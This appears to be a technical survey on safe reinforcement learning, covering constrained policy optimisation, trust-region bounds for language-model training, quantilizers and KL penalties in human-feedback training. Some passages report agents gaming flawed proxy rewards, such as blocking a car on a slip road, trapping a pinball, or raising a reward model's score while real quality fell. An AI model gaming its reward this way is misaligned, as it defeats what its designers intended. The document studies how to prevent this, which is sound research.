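Over five or ten runs per task, CPO brought the average cost almost directly to the limit and kept it there. The baseline was a Lagrangian method, which multiplies the cost by an adjustable weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises after each round in which the measured cost exceeds d and falls after each round in which the cost is below d. This method often overshot or undershot the limit, and in one task the cost spiked when the robot learned to run. In most tasks, though, the curves show the cost plus the predicted danger, because CPO limited that sum. In a separate comparison using the true cost, CPO came close to satisfying the limit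 without the extra term, and adding the term removed almost all of the remaining error.

### Safety Gym reverses the result

Two years later, Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested CPO on harder tasks in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and got the opposite ranking. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, has three simulated robots (a point, a car and a four-legged walker) and three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box. Each combination of robot and task has two hazard densities, for a total of 18 environments, and the layout changes randomly every episode. Each step with an unsafe interaction adds a cost of 1, and the limit was 25 per 1,000-step episode.

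The table gives averages over all 18 environments, with three runs in each. Ray and colleagues scaled every figure so that PPO, trained without regard to cost, scores 1. The excess cost is how far the cost exceeds the limit at the end of training, and the cost rate is measured over all of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
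| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed 97% or more. On the four-legged robot, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO", yet neither Lagrangian method has a proposition like CPO's. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that TRPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee strict feasibility but often keeps violations under control in practice.

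The Lagrangian agents earned less reward as a result. On the four-legged robot they earned almost none, so their low costs there are weak evidence that they could do the task safely. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to CPO, because Ray and colleagues left out the network that predicts danger. They tuned all the algorithms by hand and warned that better tuning might change the results.

They attributed CPO's violations to approximation errors, but the Lagrangian methods make approximation errors too, so that can't be the whole explanation. The methods probably also differ in how they respond to persistent violations. A Lagrangian method raises its penalty weight after every round in which it measures a violation. CPO recalculates its penalty weight from scratch each round, using the same kind of prediction that was wrong in the last one. If the predictions are consistently too optimistic,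 CPO has no accumulated penalty to correct for them.

### Where the predictions go wrong

Later researchers have found several sources of error in those predictions. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pointed to the linear and quadratic approximations. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses the agent's underestimation of costs by storing unsafe states in a memory and adding to the cost of actions likely to lead back to them.

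Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, found that the theorem concerns a discounted cost over an infinite future, while Safety Gym and its successors add up undiscounted costs over a finite episode. At γ = 0.99, a cost halfway through a 1,000-step episode counts for less than 1% of an immediate one in the theorem, but for just as much in the benchmark. Setting γ to 1 would not fix the mismatch, because the formulas divide by 1 − γ. In a simple task where the cost depended only on the agent's position along a line, they found that the standard estimate of the change in cost could be off by more than 100%.

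*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that Lagrangian methods tend to oscillate around the limit and converge less reliably to a safe policy. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, attribute this to delay in the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty and is still low when a violation begins and still high after it ends. Their method adds an immediate correction whenever the cost is over the limit, and they measure how often violations occur and how long recovery takes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, adjusted the multiplier with a technique from control engineering and reduced violations by up to 74%. A reduction that large suggests that the older Lagrangian methods were still exceeding their limits often.

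Descriptions of CPO's guarantee still vary. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems, introduces an analysis of constraint breaches during training by describing each CPO update as "ensuring the new policy remains within a cumulative-cost constraint set". *ProSh* (2025) states more accurately that methods like CPO give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training, and that the accuracy of their bounds depends heavily on the size of the trust region.

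### New theorems, relaxed again

In newer methods, too, the proof often covers a different version from the one that is run. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) requires a cost of zero and proves that an idealised update reaches it when the number of states is finite. The implemented version improves safety and reward only locally, and only when their gradients are suitably aligned.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) replaces expected cost with a learned measure of future danger, because an average cost gives little warning that the current action is leading towards a violation. In a deterministic system with a deterministic policy, this measure is zero in the states from which the agent will stay safe forever. But the program uses a smooth approximation that is slightly above zero there, so in practice someone has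 to choose a small threshold to use in place of zero. The guarantee that updates improve both safety and return assumes exact gradients.

In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) address the case of a robot that does all its damage in one episode out of 40. They limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold, and extend CPO's propositions to this constraint. They state that their bound omits estimation error and loosens in the same way as CPO's as the cost discount factor approaches 1. Their experiments set that factor to exactly 1, where the bound is infinite.

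They allowed 2% of episodes to exceed the threshold, and trained each method 30 times on each of three tasks. With CPO, 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1% of episodes exceeded the threshold in the second half of training, and almost none of the runs met the 2% limit. The setting was unfavourable for CPO, which had to learn from a signal that was zero except in the few episodes that exceeded the threshold. The new method, Canary, had rates of 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%, and 82 of its 90 runs met the limit. It earned less reward than CPO on every task, and only about a third as much on one.

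Canary's success owes more to a conservative inequality than to the trust-region bound. Cantelli's inequality limits the chance that a quantity lands far above its mean, whatever its distribution. If the threshold is z standard deviations above the mean cost, the chance of exceeding it is at most 1/(1 + z²), so a 2% limit requires a margin of seven standard deviations. On two of the three tasks, every run fell short of this margin. The median margins were 6.1 and 5.0, for which the inequality guarantees only that the chance is at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The measured rates were still well below 2%, because the inequality also covers far worse distributions than the ones that occurred.

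Tangri and Calliess also checked a less cautious assumption, that total costs follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, the violation rates with the same margins would be roughly one in a billion and one in ten million. The measured rates were about two million times and thirty thousand times higher, respectively.

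## Training language models: putting the maximum back as a filter

TRPO and CPO limit the average KL because nobody could compute the maximum over all states. For language models, a program can compute part of that maximum. It already has both sets of probabilities, so it can calculate the exact KL at every token of every sampled response. Li and colleagues use this to bring the maximum back as a filter, which discards any response containing a token where the KL is too high. They call the result the first non-vacuous guarantee of steady improvement for long responses. The filter stabilised training in their experiments, but at the setting they used, the bound for a 4,096-token response is about 2,600 times the largest possible reward.

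### Why the bound grows with the square of the length

In the robot tasks, discounting made later errors count for less. Language model training normally has no discounting, because the model writes a whole response and then gets a single score. Without discounting (γ = 1), TRPO's formula divides by zero, so the proof has to use the response length T instead.

The surrogate still judges the new policy's choices in contexts that the old policy produced. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest TV between the two policies in any context. At position t, the new policy's choice of token can change the expected reward by at most 2ε. The chance that the text so far already differs is at most (t − 1)ε, which is one ε for each earlier token. The error at position t is at most twice the product of these two quantities, and adding up all positions gives

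error ≤ 4ε² Σ(t − 1) = 2T(T − 1)ε²

This is at most T(T − 1)δ by Pinsker's inequality, where δ is the largest KL divergence at any token. Doubling the response length T therefore roughly quadruples the bound.

Li and colleagues get their bound of 1,677 from an example with T = 4,096 and δ = 0.0001. With δ that small, no token's probability differs by more than 0.7 percentage points in any context. To get the bound below 1, δ would have to be under 0.00000006.

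### Two copies of the same model

In TRPO, the KL is zero until the program takes a step, so keeping the old policy is always a safe option. Language model training usually doesn't start at zero KL, because the copy of the model that generates the responses and the copy that is trained on them assign different probabilities to the same text before any update.

Developers generate text with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with other software, such as PyTorch FSDP. The two add numbers in a different order and round them differently, which causes discrepancies that are tiny for one token but accumulate over thousands.

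The two copies' probabilities can differ much more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. A rounding difference can change which experts are used, and one copy may then give a token a probability of 90% while the other gives it 0.1%.

The sampling copy may also be out of date, because large systems keep generating text while the model learns. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained on responses from copies about four or eight updates old.

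PPO's clipping works poorly for this kind of mismatch because it doesn't limit the gradient of a token from a bad response when the token's ratio is far above the range. A numerical error can then produce a huge update.

The mismatch also means that the guarantee doesn't cover the policy users normally get. The theorem compares the expected reward of the training copy with that of the sampling copy, but users normally get a third policy, the new weights running on the fast software.

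### From 1,677 to 4.1

Li and colleagues tighten the bound by improving one of its two factors, the chance that the text so far differs. The old proof bounds this chance by adding up the TV of every earlier token. In the example, this sum reaches 29 by the last token, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

KL divergences also add up across tokens, to at most (t − 1)δ. Applying Pinsker's inequality once, to this total, limits the chance to √((t − 1)δ/2), which is 0.45 at the last token. Because the square root grows more slowly, the sum over all positions is now

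error ≤ (4/3)·T^1.5·δ

as long as δ is at most 2/T. In the example, this gives 35.0.

The next improvement uses the KL of the whole response, D, instead of assuming that every token reaches the maximum. The text up to any point can differ no more than the whole response does, so the chance is at most √(D/2) at every position. The bound becomes 2T√(δD), which grows only in proportion to T if D stays fixed. When D = 0.01, the bound is 8.2. Measuring TV directly, instead of deriving it from KL, can lower the bound further. If the largest TV at a token is 0.005 and the TV between whole responses is 0.05, the bound is 4.1.

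Some of this progress comes from stronger assumptions. A maximum KL of 0.0001 per token would allow a D of up to 0.41, but the example assumes a D 41 times smaller.

Li and colleagues call the bound of 1,677 vacuous because the largest reward is 1. By that test, the bounds of 8.2 and 4.1 are also vacuous. The theorem guarantees an improvement only when the surrogate's predicted gain exceeds the bound, and even 4.1 is more than four times the largest possible gain.

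The assumed values also give a better guarantee without the theorem. If the total variation distance between whole responses is 0.05, the expected value of a reward between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.05. The bound of 4.1 on the surrogate's error is about 80 times the largest possible change in expected reward.

For a 4,096-token response, the T^1.5 bound falls below 1 only when δ is under about 0.0000029. The experiments filter at δ = 0.05, about 17,500 times higher. The T^1.5 formula doesn't apply to a δ that large, but the full version gives a bound of about 2,580.

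### Dropping the whole response

The method, Trust Region Masking (TRM), adds one check to each training step. The program stores the sampling copy's probabilities when it generates a response, and later computes the training copy's probabilities for the same text. It then computes the KL between the two at every token over the full vocabulary. If the largest value in a response exceeds δ, the program drops the whole response from the update. It still averages over all responses, so a dropped one counts as zero.

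Removing only the offending token would waste less data. But the later tokens would stay in the update, and they follow a context that the training copy might rarely produce.

Li and colleagues tested TRM on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained on competition mathematics problems and evaluated on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest. They used GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each response with the average for the same question. Besides the score, they tracked the gap between the average log probabilities that the two copies gave to the same text. Ordinary PPO clipping made this gap larger and the score worse than no clipping at all. They also tried a filter on the average KL in a response, and a combination of both filters:

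| Limit on the largest token KL | Limit on the average token KL | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | stable |
| none | 0.001 | stable |
| 0.1 | none | failed |
| none | 0.002 | failed |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | stable |

Doubling either limit made training fail, and the two looser limits worked only together. Li and colleagues explain that the maximum catches outliers while the average restricts gradual drift. They could not have used the theorem to set either limit, because its bound is vacuous at both 0.05 and 0.1. Only the experiment showed that 0.05 was safe and 0.1 wasn't.

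The maximum filter is also biased against long responses, since each extra token is another chance to exceed the limit. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it, 66% of 4,096-token responses pass but only 19% of 16,384-token ones. This is a serious drawback when hard problems need long chains of reasoning. Li and colleagues propose variants that largely avoid this bias by averaging over the response, but these variants have weaker guarantees.

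### What the acceptance rate can test

The theorem requires the KL to be at most δ in every context the model could reach, including those missing from the batch. Li and colleagues explain in a remark after their theorem that filtering out violations doesn't enforce this condition. Dropping a response changes the update but leaves both copies of the model unchanged, so the KL stays high in any context where it was already high.

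If the precondition holds, every response passes the filter. If it fails, the bound is already invalid, and the filter removes some responses, so the program maximises a different objective from the theorem's. The two objectives can differ by as much as the response length even when the filter removes very few responses, because those it removes tend to have extreme probability ratios and can dominate the original objective.

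Li and colleagues therefore use the filter for two more modest purposes. The first is to remove destructive updates. The second is to test during training whether the precondition holds, using the acceptance rate, which is the share of responses that pass the filter. They recommend keeping this rate above 70%.

This kind of test is rare and useful. Each batch provides evidence about whether the theorem's assumptions have stopped holding, and someone running TRPO has no comparable way to find out. However, the test is much better at showing that the assumptions fail than that they hold. A single rejected response proves that some reachable context exceeds the limit. At an acceptance rate of 70%, three in ten responses contain such a context, so the theorem's precondition is definitely false, even though that rate can be a sign of healthy training.

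A perfect acceptance rate over 1,000 checks is still consistent with a violation rate of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence, as are 1,000 harmless answers from a chatbot. Violations in a rare context, like the one in the counterexample about averages and maxima, can easily go undetected.

The 0.05 limit is also too loose to be useful. Even if the KL were truly below it everywhere, the bound would still be about 2,580. A useful test would need a limit near 0.0000029, and hardly any response would pass it. In a long training run with a filter, Hu and colleagues measured an average token KL of about 0.0007 to 0.0009, using an estimate that can only be too low. Even that average is more than 200 times the limit that the maximum would have to meet. In earlier runs, they required the average ratio between the two copies' probabilities to stay between 0.999 and 1.001. This rejected up to 99% of the data,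 and training collapsed.

Li and colleagues also prove a guarantee that doesn't need the precondition. It reduces the guaranteed gain by the rejection rate, the TV between whole responses, and an error term for the accepted responses. At a 70% acceptance rate, the rejection rate alone subtracts 0.3, or 30 percentage points of accuracy when a correct answer scores 1. Without the precondition, their bound on the error term grows exponentially with response length. They present the result as what masking could certify in principle, because the program's actual update follows a slightly different objective.

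### A limit at each token

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, published in February 2026, starts from the same theory but keeps most of each response. It gives two lower bounds on the change in expected reward. With rewards of at most 1 in size, they are

change ≥ L − 2T(T − 1) · (maximum TV)²

change ≥ L − 4S

where L is the gain that the surrogate predicts and S is the expected sum of the TVs at all tokens in a response. The second bound needs no maximum and avoids the T² term, which makes it look like the result that the relaxed version needs.

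However, the second bound can never guarantee an improvement. The predicted gain L is an average of rewards multiplied by changes in token probabilities, and its size is at most 2S, so subtracting 4S always leaves −2S or less. A lemma in the same paper limits the TV between whole responses to S, which already means the expected reward cannot fall by more than 2S. The second bound is true, but it is never tighter than this limit.

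The algorithm, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), replaces PPO's clipping rule. It blocks a token's update only if the estimated divergence at that token is already above a threshold and the update would push the token's probability further from its value in the sampling copy. Comparing probabilities across the full vocabulary would take too much memory, so the usual version compares only the sampled token's probability. If that probability was 30% in the sampling copy and is 45% in the training copy, the estimated TV is 0.15. This can miss changes among the other tokens. A second version also tracks the 20 most likely tokens and performed about the same.

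The thresholds were 0.15 or 0.2 for TV and 0.05 for KL. At a TV of 0.2 and the 16,384-token limit of the longest runs, the first bound allows an error of about 21 million. DPPO is also open to Li and colleagues' objection to all token masking, since blocking an update doesn't reduce existing divergence.

Its experiments nonetheless broadly support the theory. One set used a small model and 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region collapsed, even at a learning rate of one millionth, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. Training collapsed again when divergence was measured from a recomputed copy of the old policy instead of the copy that generated the text. The theorem also uses divergence from the policy that generated the data, so here it was a correct guide to what to limit,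 though not to how much.

The most informative experiment was a search for the smallest restriction that would keep training stable. Blocking updates from bad responses that lowered a token's probability by more than 50 percentage points was enough, but a threshold of 80 points was too loose. The extreme updates that caused the collapse made up at most 0.5% of the total, so they would barely have changed an average over all tokens.

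In five larger experiments, on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached higher scores than GRPO with clipping. It also did well when a learned model of human preferences supplied the reward. In that experiment, the learned reward rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, while scores on AlpacaEval, a separate test of answer quality, fell. A guarantee of steady improvement would not have prevented this, because the theorem is about the reward used in training, which did improve.

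### A comparison of the filters

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared both TRM filters with DPPO and with their own method, CPPO, on four versions of the Qwen3 model. The scores are the best average accuracy that each method reached on the AIME contests of 2024, 2025 and 2026, in per cent:

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
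|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with clipping | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| TRM, maximum | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| TRM, average | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

The maximum filter is the closest to the theorem, but it scored below the average filter on every model. On the largest model, it reached about half the accuracy of ordinary clipping. That model is a mixture of experts, and its responses could be twice as long as the others', so expert switching and length bias probably both contributed. Mao and colleagues took the settings for TRM from the original paper, whose experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model without experts. Retuning the limit for the larger model might improve accuracy, but needing to retune it would confirm that the theorem doesn't determine its value.

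CPPO uses a sharper version of the theorem. An early change affects everything written after it, so the error at a token grows with the number of tokens still to come. CPPO therefore allows less divergence at the start of a response than at the end. It also keeps a running budget, which tightens the limit once the text so far has diverged too much. With the settings for the 1.7B model and 8,000 tokens, the bound is still around 360,000, though this is about eight times smaller than the corresponding bound for DPPO.

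On the three base models, the program sets the budget from the response's own divergences, within a fixed range. A response that has drifted further can therefore get a larger budget, which is odd for a safety limit. Stricter limits for early tokens were better supported, since scores fell when Mao and colleagues shuffled the same limits across positions.

### The theorem in later work

Papers from later in 2026 still cite the improvement theorem and then replace its maximum. In *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) quote the guarantee with the largest KL over all prompts, but two equations later they substitute a batch average "for tractability". From this they derive a clipping range that is wider for correct answers to hard questions. The final widths are tuned hyperparameters and differ by more than a factor of ten between two of the models.

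Averages per token can also miss how much a whole response may change. *TeamTR* (2026), which applies trust regions to teams of language models, converts a limit on the average token KL into a limit on the whole message's KL by multiplying it by the maximum length. The TRM limit of 0.001 therefore allows 4.1 nats over 4,096 tokens. Pinsker's inequality is vacuous at that level, so the two copies could write almost entirely different responses.

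Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA prove a bound that uses the expected KL in the contexts the sampling copy visits, so it needs no maximum over contexts. The bound is very loose. If a total KL of 0.01 is spread evenly over 4,096 tokens, it permits an error of about 386 times the largest advantage.

Their program filters whole responses by the average of the one-token KL estimate that DPPO uses. They state that any response above the limit also has a true average KL above it, but that passing the filter puts no upper bound on the true average KL. They recommend a default limit of 0.05 but used 0.001 to 0.01 in their main experiments.

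The filter made little difference at first. After about 4,000 updates of a small reasoning model, accuracy on AIME problems was 30.8% with the filter and 30.7% without it. After about 5,900 updates, accuracy was 33.7% with the filter and 30.6% without it. On another small model, a limit of 0.003 removed only 0.13% of responses. From the 2,000th update on, that limit gave slightly better results than a limit of 0.001.

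Hu and colleagues also found that training collapsed after about 1,200 updates when they filtered single tokens, but stayed stable when they filtered whole responses with the same limit. DPPO succeeded with single tokens, but Hu and colleagues' token filter used a KL limit of 0.001, which is 50 times stricter than DPPO's, and it blocked even the updates that would have brought the two copies closer together. The details of a filter may matter more than whether it acts on tokens or on whole responses.

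*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the surrogate's error by weighting each token by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for all the text up to and including that token. With exact advantages, the surrogate then equals the true change in reward. The paper's proposition is that the true change is at least as large as this surrogate minus a KL penalty. That is true for any penalty, including zero, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the KL limit.

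The estimates are now the difficult part. If every token's ratio is 1.001, the product over 4,096 tokens is about 60, and slightly larger ratios make it enormous. The program therefore takes the t-th root of the product at position t, which turns 60 back into 1.001, and clips the result. The exact identity doesn't hold for these roots. On a 30-billion-parameter model, EPIC scored 6.5 percentage points higher than GSPO, an existing method that clips one ratio for the whole response.

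Developers of large models haven't settled on one rule either. *EPIC* lists DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 as using token-by-token clipping, and Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld as using GSPO. Both rules limit probability ratios without checking the maximum KL that the theorem requires.

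## Quantilizers and the KL penalty: limiting every probability ratio or only the average

The trust regions in TRPO and its successors measure how far a policy has moved from the previous one, so many small steps can still take a model far from where it started. Quantilizers and KL penalties measure the distance from a fixed starting point instead. A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become, and a two-line proof shows that this also limits expected harm. The KL penalty, which developers use when they train language models on human feedback, limits only the average log ratio between the new model and the starting one, so a rare event can still become far more common.

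### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to agents that always take the action with the highest expected utility. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent assigned to make money on the stock market that has no reason to avoid crashing it.

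A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a human trader might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its base probability. At q = 1 it imitates the trader. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to always picking the action with the highest expected utility among those the trader might take.

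Let P₀(a) be the base probability of an action and P(a) the quantilizer's. Keeping a fraction q of the total probability and rescaling it to add up to 1 divides each surviving probability by q. An action on the boundary gets less than that, because only part of its probability falls within the top fraction. So P(a) ≤ P₀(a)/q for every action, and for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P₀(a)c(a)

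A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. If human traders cause a crash with probability one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that uses their behavior as its base distribution causes one with probability at most one in 100,000. The bound holds for every cost function, so nobody has to write one down. MIRI adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that satisfy this bound.

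The factor 1/q in the bound is tight, because expected harm rises by a factor of 1/q when every harmful action ranks in the top fraction q. Something close to this can happen in practice, since harmful shortcuts often score well.

A program can get the same kind of guarantee by drawing n answers from a base model and keeping the one with the highest score. An answer can be kept only if it is drawn, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. But producing each final answer takes n times as much computation. Training a network to act like a quantilizer directly would avoid this, but one participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, called that an open problem.

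### What the proof assumes

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If the human traders cause a crash 1% of the time, the bound for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is vacuous, because it allows a crash every time.

The proof is also limited to a single choice. An agent that makes ten choices in a row, each with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of ten actions ten billion times more likely. If every token in a 4,096-token response had the same limit, no token could become more than about 1.0006 times more likely without letting the ratio for the whole response reach 10. A quantilizer for long tasks therefore has to rank whole plans or responses. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

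Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined the assumption that costs are never negative. Carey splits an agent's true performance into the reward the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. Suppose the hidden part averages at least −k over a set of human demonstrations. If it is never positive, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its written reward minus k/q. If it can be positive without limit, there is no guarantee. For example, if the hidden part is +100 in half of the demonstrations and −100 in the other half, it averages 0, but the quantilizer may keep only the demonstrations where it is −100.

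Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks in which the written reward was a poor proxy for the real goal. A hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward instead of for moving, a car between two hills earned it for being further to the right, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the written reward exploited it and did badly at the real goal, while quantilizers did better.

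Plain imitation of the demonstrations was harder to beat. A quantilizer clearly beat it only on the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The guarantee applied only to pinball. Carey's quantilizers were also relaxed, because they were networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations, and such networks only approximate the top fraction. Approximating that fraction is harder with small samples, and the top 1% of Carey's 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

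### The KL penalty in human-feedback training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a language model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model makes mistakes, and training for a high score tends to find them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

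average reward − β · KL(new‖start)

The coefficient β is a tuned hyperparameter. Some programs adjust it during training to keep the KL near a target (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula for training in which the reward comes from a correctness check instead of human preferences.

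The exact solution to this problem has a stronger property than a limited average. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives it as the starting model with each answer's probability reweighted by its reward:

P(y) = P₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here R(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no answer can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was. At β = 0.1, this limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The exact solution therefore limits every ratio, as a quantilizer does.

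This limit disappears in practice because learned rewards often have no upper bound and practical algorithms only approximate the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes. Without an exact solution, the penalty limits only the average log ratio. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a policy that does at least as well as the starting model on the penalised objective must have a KL of at most 10 nats, but its individual probability ratios can be much larger than e¹⁰.

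### Three limits on a one-in-a-million event

Suppose the starting model gives dangerous instructions in one answer out of a million. How common can these answers become after training?

If no answer can become more than e¹⁰ times likelier, their share stays below 2.2%.

A weaker limit applies to the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which is the average ratio under the new model, minus 1:

χ² = Σ P(a) · P(a)/P₀(a) − 1

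If every ratio is at most e¹⁰, then the average ratio is too, and χ² is at most e¹⁰ − 1. The reverse isn't true, because the average can stay below e¹⁰ even when one ratio is far above it. When an event's probability goes from p to x, χ² must be at least (x − p)²/(p(1 − p)). If p is 10⁻⁶, setting this equal to e¹⁰ − 1 gives x = 14.8%, the highest probability that the limit on χ² allows.

KL averages log ratios, and an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so a χ² of at most e¹⁰ − 1 implies a KL of at most 10 nats. Again, the reverse isn't true. The KL must be at least

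x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p))

which reaches 10 nats only at x = 76%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with e¹ in place of e¹⁰:

| What the limit applies to | Highest share at e¹⁰ (10 nats) | Highest share at e¹ (1 nat) |
|---|---|---|
| every ratio | 2.2% | 0.00027% |
| χ² | 14.8% | 0.13% |
| KL | 76% | 9.5% |

Tightening the KL limit widens the gap. At 10 nats, the KL limit allows 35 times as many dangerous answers as the ratio limit, and at 1 nat, 35,000 times as many.

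A quantilizer with q = e⁻¹⁰ has a KL of 10 nats. A model that gives dangerous instructions in three answers out of four can have the same KL, so a developer who measures only the KL cannot tell the two apart.

Limiting total variation distance would be even worse. A limit of 0.1 lets an event that the starting model never produces reach a probability of 10%, whereas the other three limits keep it at zero. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) also proved, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely.

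### A theorem about the true reward

A limit on rare events doesn't tell a developer whether training has made the answers better. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a bound that does. They call the reward used in training the proxy and the one the designer cares about the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the two over the base policy's behaviour, and measure each reward in units of its own standard deviation there. Then, for any policy that does only things the base policy might do,

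true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The proof starts by subtracting from the proxy the part that follows the true reward. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can change the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), so the proxy can rise by at most that much without a matching rise in the true reward.

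This bound can guarantee an improvement at a setting someone might use. If a quantilizer picks from the top 10% of answers by proxy reward, the correlation is 0.9, and proxy rewards follow a normal distribution, then the proxy gain is 1.75 standard deviations and χ² is 9. The true reward therefore rises by at least 0.50 standard deviations. With the top 1%, the proxy gain is 2.67 standard deviations but χ² is 99, and the bound allows the true reward to fall by as much as 1.9 standard deviations.

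Its constants are also easier to find than the largest advantage in the TRPO theorem. A developer can estimate r and the standard deviations by having people score a sample of the base model's answers.

For agents that act over many steps, the theorem compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. A penalty on the action probabilities alone is not enough. In one of the paper's simulations, a program gives insulin to a diabetic patient. Giving slightly less each time barely changes the action probabilities, but over time takes the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt, penalizing changes in action probabilities is equivalent to penalizing changes in how often the policy visits each combination of state and action.

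### The coefficient in the theorem and the ones that worked

To make the bound as high as possible, the program should maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where

λ = σ√(1 − r²)

and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. At r = 0.9, λ is 0.44σ. For the same reason as in TRPO's proof, the exact solution never does worse than the base policy. A larger λ is also safe.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not set λ this way in their experiments. They tried values from σ down to 0.01σ, or down to 0.0001σ for a language model, and reported the one that gave the highest true reward. They compared χ² with the usual KL penalty on action probabilities, which has no such theorem, and with training on the proxy alone. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin:

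| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, the agent did far worse than the base policy on every task. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and the agent learned to stop a car on the slip road so that traffic on the motorway never had to slow down. A well-chosen χ² penalty improved on the base policy on every task. The KL penalty gave almost no improvement on the pandemic task and none on the insulin task.

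The best value of λ was 0.2σ for the traffic, insulin and tomato tasks, which is the value the theorem gives if the correlation is 0.98. For the pandemic task the best value was 0.02σ, which would require a correlation of 0.9998.

The language model result is much further from the theorem's prediction. The proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters served as the true reward. The best coefficient was 0.0008, or about 0.001σ. The theorem predicts that value only if the two rewards have a correlation of 0.9999995, which isn't plausible for two such different models.

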